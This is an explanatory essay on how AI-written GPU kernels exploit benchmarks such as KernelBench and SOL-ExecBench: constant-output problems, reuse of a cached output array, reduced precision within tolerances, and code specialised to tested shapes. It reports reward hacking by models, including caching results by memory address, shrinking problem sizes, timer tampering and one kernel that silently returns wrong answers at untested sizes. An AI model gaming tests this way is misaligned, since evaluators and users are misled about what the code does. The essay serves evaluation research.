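Engineers call a check like this a guard. If `min_value` is anything else, the program runs a fallback, a general version that performs the original steps. Without the guard, the program would wrongly return zeros even when a user set `min_value` to 0.5. The guard is therefore evidence against one kind of gaming, in which the model merely memorizes the test's expected output.

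However, the guard is stricter than necessary. For any value m of `min_value`, the third step lowers everything above m to m, and the fourth raises everything below m to m, so every entry is m regardless of the input. (If m is above `max_value`, PyTorch returns `max_value` everywhere, which is also constant.) The convolution in the fallback therefore doesn't affect the output either. KernelBench never runs the fallback, because its `min_value` is always 0. The guard makes the program safer to reuse, but the problem still doesn't test convolutions.

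### From 29× to 121×

Returning zeros accounts for only part of the reported speedup. Li, Sun and colleagues identified four techniques in the program and timed all 16 combinations. Besides the mathematical short-circuit, the program creates its zero-filled outputs in advance, checks directly for the standard input shape, and calculates the convolution's parameters once instead of on every run.

| Techniques in use | Speedup |
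|---|---|
| Short-circuit alone | 29.2× |
| Short-circuit and outputs created in advance | 29.2× |
| Short-circuit, outputs created in advance and shape check | 28.6× |
| Short-circuit, shape check and precalculated parameters | 32.8× |
| All four | 120.9× |
| Any combination without the short-circuit | 1.0× |

The jump at the end occurs because the program no longer fills the output on every call. The output has 128 × 16 × 14 × 30 × 30 entries and occupies about 103 million bytes, so an A100 needs about 0.07 milliseconds just to fill it with zeros. With all four techniques, the program fills an array once, when it creates the layer, and returns that same array on every call, so the GPU does no work during the timing.

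This conflicts with the prompt, which tells the model not to "cache or reuse previous results" and requires the code to execute fully on each run. One could reply that a constant is not a previous result. But sharing one array also introduces a bug:

```
y = model(x1)    # zeros
y += 1           # the caller edits its own result
z = model(x2)    # now all ones
```

The caller's edit changes the stored array, so the next call sets `z` to ones instead of the zeros the reference would return. KernelBench compares outputs but never edits them, so its check can't expose the fault, even with the 1,000 random inputs that Li, Sun and colleagues used. A program with only the short-circuit can create a new array on each call and safely replace the reference, with a 29× speedup. The 121× version is unsafe unless it copies the array before returning it, which would lose most of the extra speed.

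Li, Sun and colleagues present the 120× speedup as a discovery that human developers might have overlooked, but they classify two other shortcuts their model learned during training as reward hacking. One was to store results under the memory address of the input and return them when that address came up again. The other was to shrink the batch size and other dimensions of the problem. They are right to call both reward hacking, because neither program computes the required function.

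### Other problems with constant answers

Two more of the ten largest speedups in the CUDA-L1 results come from problems of this kind. In task 80, with a speedup of 31×, the reference code that Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, has published comes down to four lines:

```
y = linear(x)
y = largest(y, dim=max_dim)
y = y - mean(y, dim=1)
y = gelu(y)
```

The first line multiplies matrices to produce 128 rows of 1,024 numbers. Since `max_dim` is 1, the second line keeps only the largest number in each row. The third subtracts each row's mean, which leaves 0 because the row now has only one number. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, maps 0 to 0. If `max_dim` were 0, the second line would keep the largest number in each column, and the answer would depend on the input.

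In task 66, with a speedup of 14.5×, the reference multiplies matrices, applies dropout, averages each row down to one number and applies softmax. Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(x)[i] = exp(x[i]) ÷ (exp(x[1]) + … + exp(x[n]))

A list with one number has one share, so the output is always 1.

Other AI-written solutions use the same shortcuts. *2.80. GEMM Max-Reduce Mean-Subtraction GELU*, a page that records the steps of an optimization run, lists a program for task 80 that returns zeros and runs 4.26 times as fast as the original. According to the accompanying explanation, this is not "cheating", because the operations themselves determine the result. If `max_dim` is not 1, the program stops with an error instead of falling back to the full computation. For task 66, *2.66. Matrix Multiplication, Dropout, Mean and Softmax* lists a genuine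 CUDA kernel that writes the number 1 into every position and runs 7.29 times as fast as the original. The kernel is competently written, and the explanation describes a change to its loop that helps it scale to larger outputs, but the task doesn't need this kernel work.

A kernel that returns a constant can also contain code that appears to compute the answer. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* prints a kernel for a problem with a 3D transposed convolution, an average over channels and a softmax over the one remaining channel. The softmax again gives 1, and the last two steps turn it into tanh(1), about 0.76, times a fixed scale. The kernel's source contains a complete convolution in nested loops, but the program never uses the resulting sum. It writes the constant instead and runs 124 times as fast as the reference. Compilers remove calculations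 whose results a program never uses, so NVIDIA's compiler almost certainly deleted the convolution. Someone who skims the source would see a handwritten convolution, and a harness that records kernel launches would record a real launch. Only the running time or a close reading of the last few lines would reveal the shortcut.

*KernelBench-Verified* lists task 23 as another constant problem, along with 80 and 83. The reference for task 23 applies a convolution and group normalization, then averages the result. Normalization subtracts the mean of each group, which makes the overall average zero. PyTorch's group normalization then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. These start at 1 and 0, so the average is still zero in a new layer, but it generally isn't once training has changed them. The paper's claim that the output is zero for all weights is therefore too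 strong for the usual form of the layer. A program that returns zeros for task 23 would pass on a new layer but could fail on a trained one, while tasks 80 and 83 give zero in both cases.

GPT-5.5 returned a tensor of zeros for all three, with speedups of 71× on task 23, 34× on task 80 and 235× on task 83. Zeros are correct for every input to tasks 80 and 83, so testing on hidden inputs cannot rule out those answers. *KernelBench-Verified* therefore blames the benchmark for all three problems rather than the kernels.

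### Answers that only look constant

A constant can pass a test even when the true answer varies. KernelBench's original softmax problem uses rows of 16,384 random numbers. Softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they average 0.00006, and even the largest is usually a few thousandths. Every output is within 0.01 of zero, so a program that returned only zeros would pass at KernelBench's tolerance, although softmax never returns zeros for inputs like these.

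Averages over random data have a similar weakness. Suppose a problem asks for the mean squared difference between two lists of numbers drawn at random from the standard normal distribution. The expected answer is 2. With half a million pairs, the actual answer typically differs from 2 by about 0.004, so a program that always returns 2 would pass, though it would be useless on real data. *KernelClaw* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents for optimizing kernels, excludes a kernel that did not compute the same thing as its reference but could pass because the test drew its predictions independently at random.

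These programs are wrong, but the zeros for task 83 are right because one can prove from the code alone that no finite input changes the answer. For the softmax and the squared difference, one can show only that the test's inputs and tolerance don't reveal a change.

Before running its own tests, METR applied filters designed to catch both kinds. It removed problems whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, changed too little from one random seed to the next, or were too uniform along one dimension. The filters removed 45 of the 250 problems by METR's count and 43 by Stanford Scaling Intelligence's.

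METR gives mean(softmax(x)) as one example of a removed pattern. Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n shares that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n for every x. For the list (1, 2, 3), the shares are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and their mean is 1/3. A program can therefore return 1/n without reading the values in x.

METR's other example, relu(x − 2), does depend on x, but only where x is above 2. If x comes from the standard normal distribution, about 98% of the outputs are zero. If earlier steps of a network reduce the standard deviation of x to 0.3, a test will almost never contain a value above 2. A program that always returned zeros would then pass the test but give wrong outputs to users with larger inputs.

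METR repaired some problems instead of removing them. It varied the models' weights so that a stored output would no longer match, and for some loss functions and averages it randomized the variance of the inputs. In the squared-difference example, the expected answer would then change from test to test, so a program that always returned 2 would fail.

### Repairing the benchmark

Stanford Scaling Intelligence kept more of the original problems when it prepared KernelBench v0.1, replacing a problem only if it could not be repaired. It kept unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged if they reflect standard practice, for example in classification, or if they test a difficult edge case. This makes sense if the benchmark should resemble real code, which contains plenty of wasted computation. When a model finds and removes that waste, users can keep the speedup.

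Most of the repairs at Level 2 concern steps that cancel each other out. The listed examples are a softmax after a global mean, an upsampling step followed by pooling that undoes it, and a second normalization that has no effect after the first. Deleting the second normalization is an ordinary optimization, because the answer still depends on the input and the model still has to write or call everything else. The softmax after a mean makes the entire problem pointless, because the output is all ones whatever the input.

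Swapping the last two steps of task 66, so that the softmax comes before the mean, would not fix it, because the result would be METR's mean(softmax(x)), which is also constant. Removing the mean would work, because the softmax would then cover a full row of numbers. Task 83 would be fixed if the third step compared with `max_value` instead of `min_value`. The third and fourth steps together would then limit each number to the range from 0 to 1, and the output would depend on the convolution again. The third step would still be redundant, since the fourth does the same job, and a model could fairly gain a small speedup by deleting it.

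According to the v0.1 post, each Level 2 problem should now produce outputs that vary with the inputs. But *KernelBench-Verified*, published about a year later, still had to exclude tasks 23, 80 and 83 because their outputs were constant. A program that checked all 250 problems for constant outputs found no others. The paper kept other problems whose outputs depend on the input, since a kernel does some real computation there, even if very little.

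Automatic filters can miss a problem whose output is constant or remove a good problem. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* combines four numerical tests, modeled on METR's, with a review by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that looks for inefficient or redundant reference code. According to the paper's lists, only the numerical tests caught task 80, and only the review caught task 83. Together the filters flagged 88 of the 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2, including a matrix multiplication followed by a bias and ReLU, which is a common sequence and not degenerate.

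Without the flagged problems, the average speedup in that paper fell from 3.13× to 1.49×. The lower figure is a more trustworthy measure of kernel writing, but it also leaves out legitimate gains from fusion. *KernelFoundry* (2026), which presents another kernel-optimization system, reports that the language model's judgments were sometimes wrong on closer inspection. It argues that problems with inefficient references need not be removed, because the comparison is still fair. By its count, filtering out problems only for small output ranges, small variation and weak dependence on the input would keep 223 of the 250.

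Lin and colleagues look for such faults before they publish a problem. They had AI agents optimize every candidate problem for SOL-ExecBench and dropped those where an agent could gain a high speedup from a loophole in the specification. The harness also rejects an all-zero output when the reference output is not trivial. This rule is sensible but would not help with task 83, where the reference also returns all zeros.

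### Compilers and evaluators

Compilers also remove computation that the answer doesn't need, and programmers welcome this. If a compiler turned task 83 into a constant, nobody would accuse it of gaming. Compilers usually delete code when nothing uses its result, but here the normalization step uses the convolution's result. A compiler would instead have to track the range of possible values through the third and fourth steps. torch.compile apparently doesn't do this, since the top Level 2 speedup over it in the CUDA-L1 results is still 69×.

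Finding such a shortcut takes some skill, and models don't always succeed. Neither Task 23 nor the transposed-convolution problem is among CUDA-L1's ten largest speedups, so its programs for them ran at most 10.5 times as fast as the references. These problems could help an evaluator test whether a model can spot wasted work in AI code, for example by checking whether it recognizes the pattern when `min_value` is 0.5 as well as when it is 0.

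An evaluator learns almost nothing about kernel writing from a program that returns zeros. *KernelClaw* calls the zero answer to task 80 a "degenerate shortcut or benchmark artifact" and excludes it as evidence of kernel optimization. The size of the speedup is also an arbitrary measure of skill. If the author of task 83 doubled the number of input channels, the reference would do more arithmetic and the program that returns zeros would take the same time as before, so the speedup would rise even though the model had done nothing better.

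It is also hard to name a user who would benefit, because a network with task 83 as a layer would discard everything it had computed up to that point. An engineer who found this in a working system would report it, and its owner would probably correct the layer, after which the shortcut would no longer apply. A model can likewise report that the output never depends on the input. Li, Sun and colleagues prompted the model to describe its optimization strategy before giving the code, so it could report the problem there.

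For these reasons, an evaluator should treat the 29× program for task 83 as a correct answer to a faulty question, and drop the problem from the score without counting the answer as gaming. The diagonal rewrite deserves credit as an optimization, but not as evidence of skill at writing kernels. The step from 29× to 121× differs from both because it conflicts with the prompt and makes the program unsafe to use.

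Dropping the problem matters more in training, because a reward of 120 for returning a constant could teach a model to look for constants everywhere. Li, Sun and colleagues limited this effect by measuring each reward in standard deviations from the average and capping it at 1.5. A 120× speedup then earns no more than any other result at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The cap also applies to legitimate speedups.

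### What outliers do to an average

Li, Sun and colleagues report a mean speedup of 3.12× over the 250 KernelBench problems and a median of 1.42×. A few very large speedups account for much of the gap. The 250 speedups add up to 780, and the ten largest make up 334 of that.

Tasks 83, 80 and 66, whose answers are constant, contribute 120.3 + 31.3 + 14.5, or 166. Without them the mean would be

(780 − 166) ÷ 247 = 2.49

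The effect is larger on Level 2, which contains all three problems. Leaving out these three problems in a hundred lowers the mean speedup from 3.55× to 1.95×. The median is 1.39× and would barely change.

METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n speedups together and takes the n-th root. This reduces the influence of outliers without removing it. Replacing a speedup of 1× with one of 120.3× on one problem out of 250 multiplies the geometric mean by the 250th root of 120.3, which is 1.019, a rise of about 2%. In the CUDA-L1 results, the same replacement raises the ordinary mean from 2.64× to 3.12×, or 18%.

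An outlier can reverse a comparison. Li, Sun and colleagues ran the programs they had optimized for the A100 on other GPUs and found a higher mean speedup on the H100, at 3.85×, than on the A100. They take this as a sign that the techniques suit the H100 especially well. But the largest speedup on the H100 was 368×, which adds almost 1.5 to the mean. Without the top result on each GPU, the mean is 2.39× on the H100 and 2.65× on the A100. The median is also lower on the H100, at 1.32× compared with 1.42× on the A100.

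## Computing in lower precision

A program can do all of the reference's arithmetic and still save most of the time by using numbers with fewer digits. Suppose a task's reference multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 32-bit numbers, and an AI model returns this:

```
def forward(self, A, B):
    return torch.matmul(A.half(), B.half()).float()
```

The program converts both matrices to a 16-bit format, multiplies them and converts the result back to 32 bits. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second but only 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit ones, according to slides from Stanford's CS348K course (2026). The multiplication therefore takes at least 0.44 milliseconds instead of 7.05. The conversions only move data and add about 0.20 milliseconds, so the speedup could reach 11×. The output has the same type and shape as the reference output, but the numbers typically agree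 to only about three digits.

### Range and significant digits

Computers store fractions in a binary version of scientific notation. Some bits hold the exponent, which determines how large or small a number can be. Others hold the mantissa, which determines how many significant digits it has. Each format also has a sign bit. The mantissa has an implied leading 1 that isn't stored, so a 10-bit mantissa gives 11 significant bits.

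| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest number | 1/3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.33333334 |
| TF32 | 8 | 11 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.33325 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.33325 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.33398 |

The bit counts for TF32 come from MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a user guide for a medical-imaging library, and the others come from Zero to AI's *Section 2*, a set of course notes.

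FP16 is more precise than BF16 but has a much smaller range. If every entry of both matrices is 4, each entry of the product is 4096 × 16, or 65,536. That just exceeds FP16's limit, so the program above returns infinity, while in BF16 it would return exactly 65,536. A test that draws its inputs from a standard normal distribution will practically never expose the overflow.

### An 8× speedup from one setting

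TF32 is a way of calculating rather than a storage format. The matrices stay in 32 bits, but the GPU's matrix hardware reads only the first 10 bits of each mantissa. On an A100 this raises the peak rate from 19.5 to 156 trillion operations per second, as Hugging Face's *RFC*, a discussion of PyTorch's default, notes. A programmer turns it on with one line:

```
torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision = "tf32"
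```

Lower precision reduces the minimum time for the 4096 × 4096 multiplication from 7.05 to 0.88 milliseconds, an 8× speedup without a new kernel. An older version of PyTorch's documentation reports an actual speedup of about 7× for a large multiplication, with a relative error about a hundred times as large as in FP32.

The line's effect depends on the PyTorch version. Before version 1.12, PyTorch used TF32 for matrix multiplications by default, so the reference would already have had the speedup. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), TF32 is now off by default for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions. A reference convolution on 32-bit numbers may therefore already run with 11 significant bits, in which case a submission that uses TF32 for it loses no precision relative to the reference. Under these defaults, using TF32 for a matrix multiplication does reduce precision.

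PyTorch recommends the setting for any network that doesn't need full 32-bit precision, so an engineer with a slow model should try it early. Turning it on shows no more skill at writing kernels than calling a library function does. The setting also affects every matrix multiplication in the program, not just the one in the task. If a harness runs the reference in the same process after the submission has changed the setting, the reference becomes faster too and makes the same kind of rounding error. The speedup then largely disappears, and the correctness check can no longer detect the loss of precision.

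### What a tolerance of 0.01 lets through

One can estimate the error of the 16-bit program by hand. Rounding a number to 11 significant bits changes it by at most one part in 2,048. For numbers from a standard normal distribution, the typical change is about 0.0002. A product of two rounded numbers carries both errors, which together come to about 0.0003. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum of 4,096 such products. The errors are positive as often as negative and partly cancel, so they grow with the square root of the number of terms:

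typical error ≈ 0.0003 × √4096 ≈ 0.019

KernelBench accepts an entry if

|candidate − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

The correct entries have a typical size of 64, where the error limit is 0.65, so most of them pass easily. But for entries near zero, the limit is barely above 0.01, which is less than the typical error. By this estimate, about 1% of the entries fail, and KernelBench rejects the program if even one entry fails.

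Other inputs lead to a different verdict on the same code:

| Inputs | Typical size of an entry | Typical error from rounding the inputs to FP16 | Limit at that size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both matrices standard normal | 64 | 0.019 | 0.65, but 0.01 near zero | Fail |
| One standard normal, the other with standard deviation 1/64 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02, but 0.01 near zero | Pass |
| Both uniform between 0 and 1 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 10 | Pass |

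The second row resembles a layer of a neural network, where programmers usually start with small weights to keep the outputs near 1. The error there is at least 30 times smaller than the limit. In the third row, the test has almost no power to detect errors, because the limit is 10 and the correct entries typically differ from their average by only 14. Even FP8, an 8-bit format with at most four significant bits, would pass. The typical error would be about 0.7 in the version with four significant bits.

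So a pass shows that the kernel computes roughly the right function for inputs like those in the test, but not that it is as accurate as the reference. In the first row, two correct FP32 kernels that add the terms in different orders would typically differ by less than 0.0001, about 200 times less than the error from FP16 inputs.

The estimate assumes that the kernel rounds only its inputs and keeps the running total in FP32, as the A100's matrix hardware can. If it also rounded the total to FP16 after each addition, the typical error in the first row would be about 0.6, or 30 times as large. PyTorch normally keeps totals in FP32, but on some GPUs it allows a few intermediate roundings to 16 bits to save time, and it allows them by default for BF16.

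### Is the tolerance the specification?

Someone defending the 16-bit program could argue that the task's author specified how much error is acceptable, so an engineer who uses all of that tolerance to gain speed is doing the job. Engineers in other fields treat tolerances the same way. Machinists, for example, usually don't make a part more precise than the drawing requires.

This argument largely succeeds for KernelBench, because its designers chose the 0.01 tolerance partly to allow lower precision. A Stanford team repeated the rule in a May 2025 post on AI-generated kernels. As 4o4 AI's *Surprisingly fast AI-generated kernels we didn't mean to publish yet* summarizes it, the reference code is in FP32 and lower-precision solutions are valid within the tolerance. A model that passes in FP16 has therefore not broken KernelBench's rules.

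The reply is that a tolerance exists to absorb unavoidable rounding. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results even between its own releases, so a harness that required exact equality would reject correct kernels. A much smaller tolerance would be enough to prevent this. Zero to AI's *Lab 02*, an exercise in checking kernels, sets an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 for FP32, 0.01 for FP16 and 0.1 for BF16. KernelBench checks FP32 tasks with the tolerance that *Lab 02* sets for FP16.

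Many tolerances are also not carefully chosen. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, observes that programmers pick the thresholds by hand, copy them from test to test and rarely revisit them. Such a threshold is weak evidence of how much accuracy the task's author was willing to lose.

Taken literally, the argument from the specification also permits too much, because a kernel can pass the check without being a legitimate optimization. The startup Wafer describes an AI-written kernel that requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the GPU had. It read uninitialized memory and returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds. The output still passed with tolerances of 0.001, because the task ended in a softmax over a long row and every correct output was close to zero.

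The 16-bit program is different because its error follows from the number format, so an engineer can estimate the error for any inputs within FP16's range and document it. The garbage kernel's error can't be estimated this way, and it was small only because the correct answers were small. A tolerance is best read as a limit on the error of a program that computes the required function. Whether a model may deliberately use all of that tolerance depends on whether the person who set it had lower precision in mind.

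### SOL-ExecBench's rule

In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues count it as an exploit to compute an FP32 problem in FP16 and convert the result back, as the opening program does. This was the most common exploit they found, appearing in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. But because some problems don't need all 32 bits, they permit lower precision where the input and output types match and the outputs meet tight tolerances.

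The rule works only if the tolerances are well chosen, because a conversion to lower precision counts as an optimization if it passes them and an exploit if it fails. Lin and colleagues therefore calibrate the tolerances for each workload. They run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs, and add a margin of 25%. They also set the share of entries that must match. This tolerance reflects how much the reference itself varies, which is roughly the unavoidable rounding error, so lower precision passes only where the extra error is small by that standard.

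The benchmark's 14.5% rate of reward hacking includes 259 precision cases. Without them, the rate would be about 8%. Some of these cases might be acceptable to a user who needs only three correct digits, whereas the other exploits, such as tampering with the timer, would be unacceptable at any tolerance.

Other problems in SOL-ExecBench require low precision. Lin and colleagues took 33 problems from quantized models, whose developers have converted the weights to fewer bits to save memory and time. Eighteen use FP8 and 15 use NVFP4, an NVIDIA format that gives each number 4 bits and each block of 16 numbers a shared scale. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so an NVFP4 multiplication is far less accurate than the opening program. But the task requires this format, and the harness compares the result with that of a cuBLAS routine for the same kind of arithmetic where one exists. Using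 FP32 would add accuracy the task doesn't require and lose the speed of the low-precision hardware.

### Stanford's FP32 kernels

The Stanford post shows how number format affects a comparison with expert code. The team asked AI models to write CUDA kernels for ten KernelBench Level 1 problems and reported that some matched or beat PyTorch. The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks* lists switching from FP32 to FP16 among the techniques in the most effective kernels.

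PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds to run one convolution on an NVIDIA L40S, and the first AI-written kernel took 7.02. 4o4 AI reports that the largest early gain came in round 2, when the model moved the work to the GPU's FP16 matrix hardware and cut the time from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. In round 11 it removed a "hi/lo decomposition", which usually means splitting a 32-bit number into two 16-bit parts to preserve accuracy. The final kernel took 0.795 milliseconds, about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch.

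The switch to FP16 alone doesn't explain that speedup. The first FP16 version was still less than half as fast as PyTorch, and most of the later improvements were to memory access and index calculation. PyTorch's convolution may also have used TF32, which has as many significant bits as FP16. In that case, the kernel gave up range but little precision.

Still, the team conceded that FP32 routines are less heavily tuned than 16-bit ones, since most modern AI work uses 16-bit formats. Its FP16 results support this explanation. According to CloudRift's *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B*, the same run reached only 52% of PyTorch's speed on an FP16 matrix multiplication and 9% on FP16 attention, the central operation of the Transformer. These two figures are better evidence than the FP32 results of whether AI models can match expert kernels, because experts have worked hardest on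 16-bit kernels.

An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by supplying the inputs in 16 bits. A model then gains nothing by converting to 16 bits, and the reference uses the same fast hardware. KernelBench's code now supports FP16 and BF16 for this purpose, although its published results are all in FP32. In FP32, an evaluator can get a similar effect by giving the baseline the same PyTorch settings as the candidate.

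### Accuracy where the code will run

An evaluator can also measure how the rounding affects a complete model's accuracy. MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that hardware companies use to compare their systems, does this. The first version of its rules allowed submitters to quantize a model to any format on an approved list, which ran from 4-bit integers to FP32. They could use a small fixed dataset to choose the scales, but they could not retrain the model. Nearly every submission had to reach 99% of the FP32 model's accuracy. For ResNet-50, an image classifier that labels 76.46% of test images correctly in FP32, the minimum was 75.70%.

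This rule allows large errors in individual numbers if the model's answers remain good. It also catches small errors that make the answers worse, for example by building up over many layers. Submitters still use lower precision under this rule. For version 6.0, for example, AMD ran the language model Llama 2 70B with 4-bit numbers.

The accuracy target is partly negotiated. MLPerf's designers found that small networks for phones lost too much accuracy without retraining, so they supplied versions prepared for 8-bit numbers and relaxed the targets. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) requires 99.9% of the FP32 accuracy for two of its models but only 99% for the third, BEVFormer, because published results with mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic fell between those figures. Such a target reflects what current methods can achieve as well as what a driver needs, but submitters know it in advance, and users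 care about accuracy.

Training has different requirements, because small errors can affect every later step. METR points out that developers of real applications also judge kernels by training stability, which KernelBench doesn't test. Gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight, are often tiny. FP16 holds numbers below about 0.00006 only with reduced precision, and the matrix hardware in AMD's MI200 GPUs replaces them with zero. PyTorch warns that some models then fail to converge, and by default it uses a slower workaround when computing gradients. KernelBench would miss this fault, because a gradient of 0.00003 that becomes zero is still well within its tolerance of 0.01. BF16 is less accurate for ordinary numbers, but its larger range makes it much less likely to lose small ones.

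TF32 is usually safe in training. Hugging Face cites experiments by NVIDIA's engineers in which it did not harm accuracy. MONAI adds that some users still see significant effects, and that computer graphics and kernel methods (statistical techniques unrelated to GPU kernels) may need more precision.

Scientific programs often need 64-bit accuracy but can still do much of their work in 16 bits. HPL-MxP, a supercomputer benchmark, solves a very large system of linear equations. According to SC25's *SCC25 Benchmarking Overview* (2025), it does the time-consuming step, factorizing the matrix, in FP16 and then refines the solution to 64-bit accuracy. In a typical refinement, the program substitutes its rough solution into the original equations and computes the difference between the two sides in high precision. It then uses the FP16 factors to solve for a correction, adds it to the solution and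 repeats. If each round reduces the error by a factor of 100, a solution that starts with two correct digits has 16 after seven rounds.

Such a program's speedup is legitimate because the user still gets the accuracy of the original code. The opening program skips the refinement, so the user gets a less accurate answer. Refinement can fail when the equations are close to having no unique solution, because tiny rounding errors then cause large errors in the answer. A well-written program checks how well the final solution satisfies the equations and solves them again in 64 bits if the error is still too large.

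## Code specialized to the tested shapes

A kernel can compute the right function at full precision, but only for some input sizes. KernelBench tests each problem at one fixed shape, meaning one set of input dimensions. A model that knows the shape in advance can write faster code for it, and the test doesn't measure how that code behaves at other shapes.

### How a fixed size saves time

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, print a textbook matrix multiplication that is correct only at some sizes. Each GPU thread computes one entry of the output, and the threads run in blocks of 1,024. In simplified form, the program starts them like this:

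```
int blocks = M * N / 1024;             // the output has M rows and N columns
multiply<<<blocks, 1024>>>(A, B, C);   // each thread computes one entry
```

For two 4096 × 4096 matrices, the output has 16,777,216 entries, which exactly fill 16,384 blocks of 1,024 threads, with one thread per entry. For two 1000 × 1000 matrices, the output has 1,000,000 entries. Dividing by 1,024 gives 976.56, which the program rounds down to 976 blocks. Those blocks contain 999,424 threads, so no thread computes the last 576 entries. The program reports no error, and those entries keep whatever was in memory before.

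A general version launches 977 blocks and adds a boundary check, `if (id < M * N)`, so that the 448 surplus threads don't write past the end of the matrix. The check takes almost no time here, because each thread makes it once before a long loop of multiplications. In a kernel that checks the boundary at every read inside the loop, removing the check can save noticeable time.

Fast kernels gain more from choosing the tile size in advance. A tile is the square of output entries that one block computes. If a tile has T × T entries and the matrices share an inner dimension K, the block reads T rows of one matrix and T columns of the other, or 2 × K ÷ T numbers per output entry. With K at 4096, the block reads 256 numbers per entry for 32 × 32 tiles and 64 for 128 × 128 tiles.

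At 4096 × 4096 there are 1,024 of the larger tiles, enough to occupy all 132 processors of an H100. At 512 × 512 there are only 16, so 116 processors are idle. Tiles of 32 × 32 would give 256 blocks, enough to use every processor. The kernel with large tiles is correct at both sizes but a poor choice at the smaller one.

A fixed size also lets the compiler unroll loops, which means writing out every repetition in advance. The GPU then skips counting repetitions and testing for the end of the loop. Because array lengths are fixed too, the compiler can keep small arrays in registers, the fastest storage a thread has.

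### Guards and fallbacks in ordinary tools

Compilers also specialize code to particular shapes. On the first call to a function, torch.compile generates code for the input shapes and stores guards that check whether later calls match them. If a later call has a different shape, the guard fails and the compiler generates new code, by default treating the dimension that changed as variable. After too many recompilations, it runs the function in eager mode. The user waits for the compilations but can use any size the original function accepts.

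Triton compiles a separate version of a kernel for each value of an argument the programmer marks as constant. It can also choose the tile size by timing several options. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication written by GPT-5 that has Triton time four tile configurations and use the fastest for the number of rows in the input.

An AI model can write the same protection by hand:

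```
def matmul(A, B):
    if A.shape == (4096, 4096) and B.shape == (4096, 4096):
        return matmul_4096(A, B)     # specialized kernel
    return torch.matmul(A, B)        # fallback for all other sizes
```

On KernelBench the last line never runs, so including it or making it fast doesn't raise a model's score. The CUDA-L1 program that returned zeros contained a similar check for the standard input shape.

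### A study with held-out configurations

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how such kernels behave at untested sizes. The study used 22 tasks for Apple's GPUs, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working kernel and proposed improvements over 10 to 15 rounds. After each round, the harness reported correctness and speed on a few configurations, typically three, each made up of an input size and settings such as the number system for the arithmetic. The harness kept a new kernel only if it raised the average score on these configurations.

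At the end, the harness ran the final kernel once on a configuration held out from the search. Gallego counts a kernel as a win if it is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested configurations. The win transfers if the kernel is also correct and reaches that speedup on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not transfer.

In eight of the 16 cases, the held-out configuration differed from the tested ones only in size. The table shows five of the eight:

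| Task and model | Tested sizes | Held-out size | Tested speedup | Held-out speedup | How the kernel handles size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 32³, 64³, 128³ | 256³ | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast method for sizes it checks for, slow method for the rest |
| Simulation of a magnet, GPT-5.5 | 256², 1024², 2048² | 1536² | 1.09× | 0.88× | Separate code for each tested size |
| Simulation of a fluid, GPT-5.5 | 64², 128², 256² | 192² | 1.33× | 1.01× | Special code for power-of-two sizes |
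| Statistical sampling, Opus 4.7 | 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 10.6× | Wrong output | Treats every other size as 32 |
| Simulation of a wave, Opus 4.7 | 64³, 160³, 192³ | 128³ | 1.26× | 1.00× | No special treatment |

In the first case, GPT-5.5's fallback computes each one-dimensional transform in roughly N² steps, while a fast Fourier transform takes about N × log₂ N. For N = 256, that is about 65,536 steps compared with 2,048. The kernel is correct at the held-out size but takes more than four times as long as the code it replaced.

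The sampling kernel is worse because it gives the user a wrong answer without a warning. Opus 4.7 had the compiler produce one version for each tested dimension, with every array and loop fixed at that length, and sent every other dimension to the version for 32. A final branch that called the original kernel or stopped with an error would have prevented this without slowing the tested dimensions.

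A failure to transfer isn't always a fault. In the wave simulation at 128³, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so no kernel could have reached a 1.05× speedup.

### What the 30% includes

Ten of the 16 kernels were slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the same speed. Gallego sorted the cases by cause. Nine kernels had faster code for the tested configurations and correct but unoptimized code for the rest. Two had errors in code that the search never ran, three used a strategy that suited only the tested data or sizes, and two had no room to improve. Excluding the last two, 14 of 53 wins (26%) failed for reasons a better kernel could have avoided.

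The true rate is uncertain. Gallego ran each model once per task on one type of chip, and a 95% interval would run from about 20% to 44% even if the 53 wins were independent. The causes are also partly a matter of judgment. An AI auditor assigned them, and a second AI auditor that hadn't seen the first one's grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

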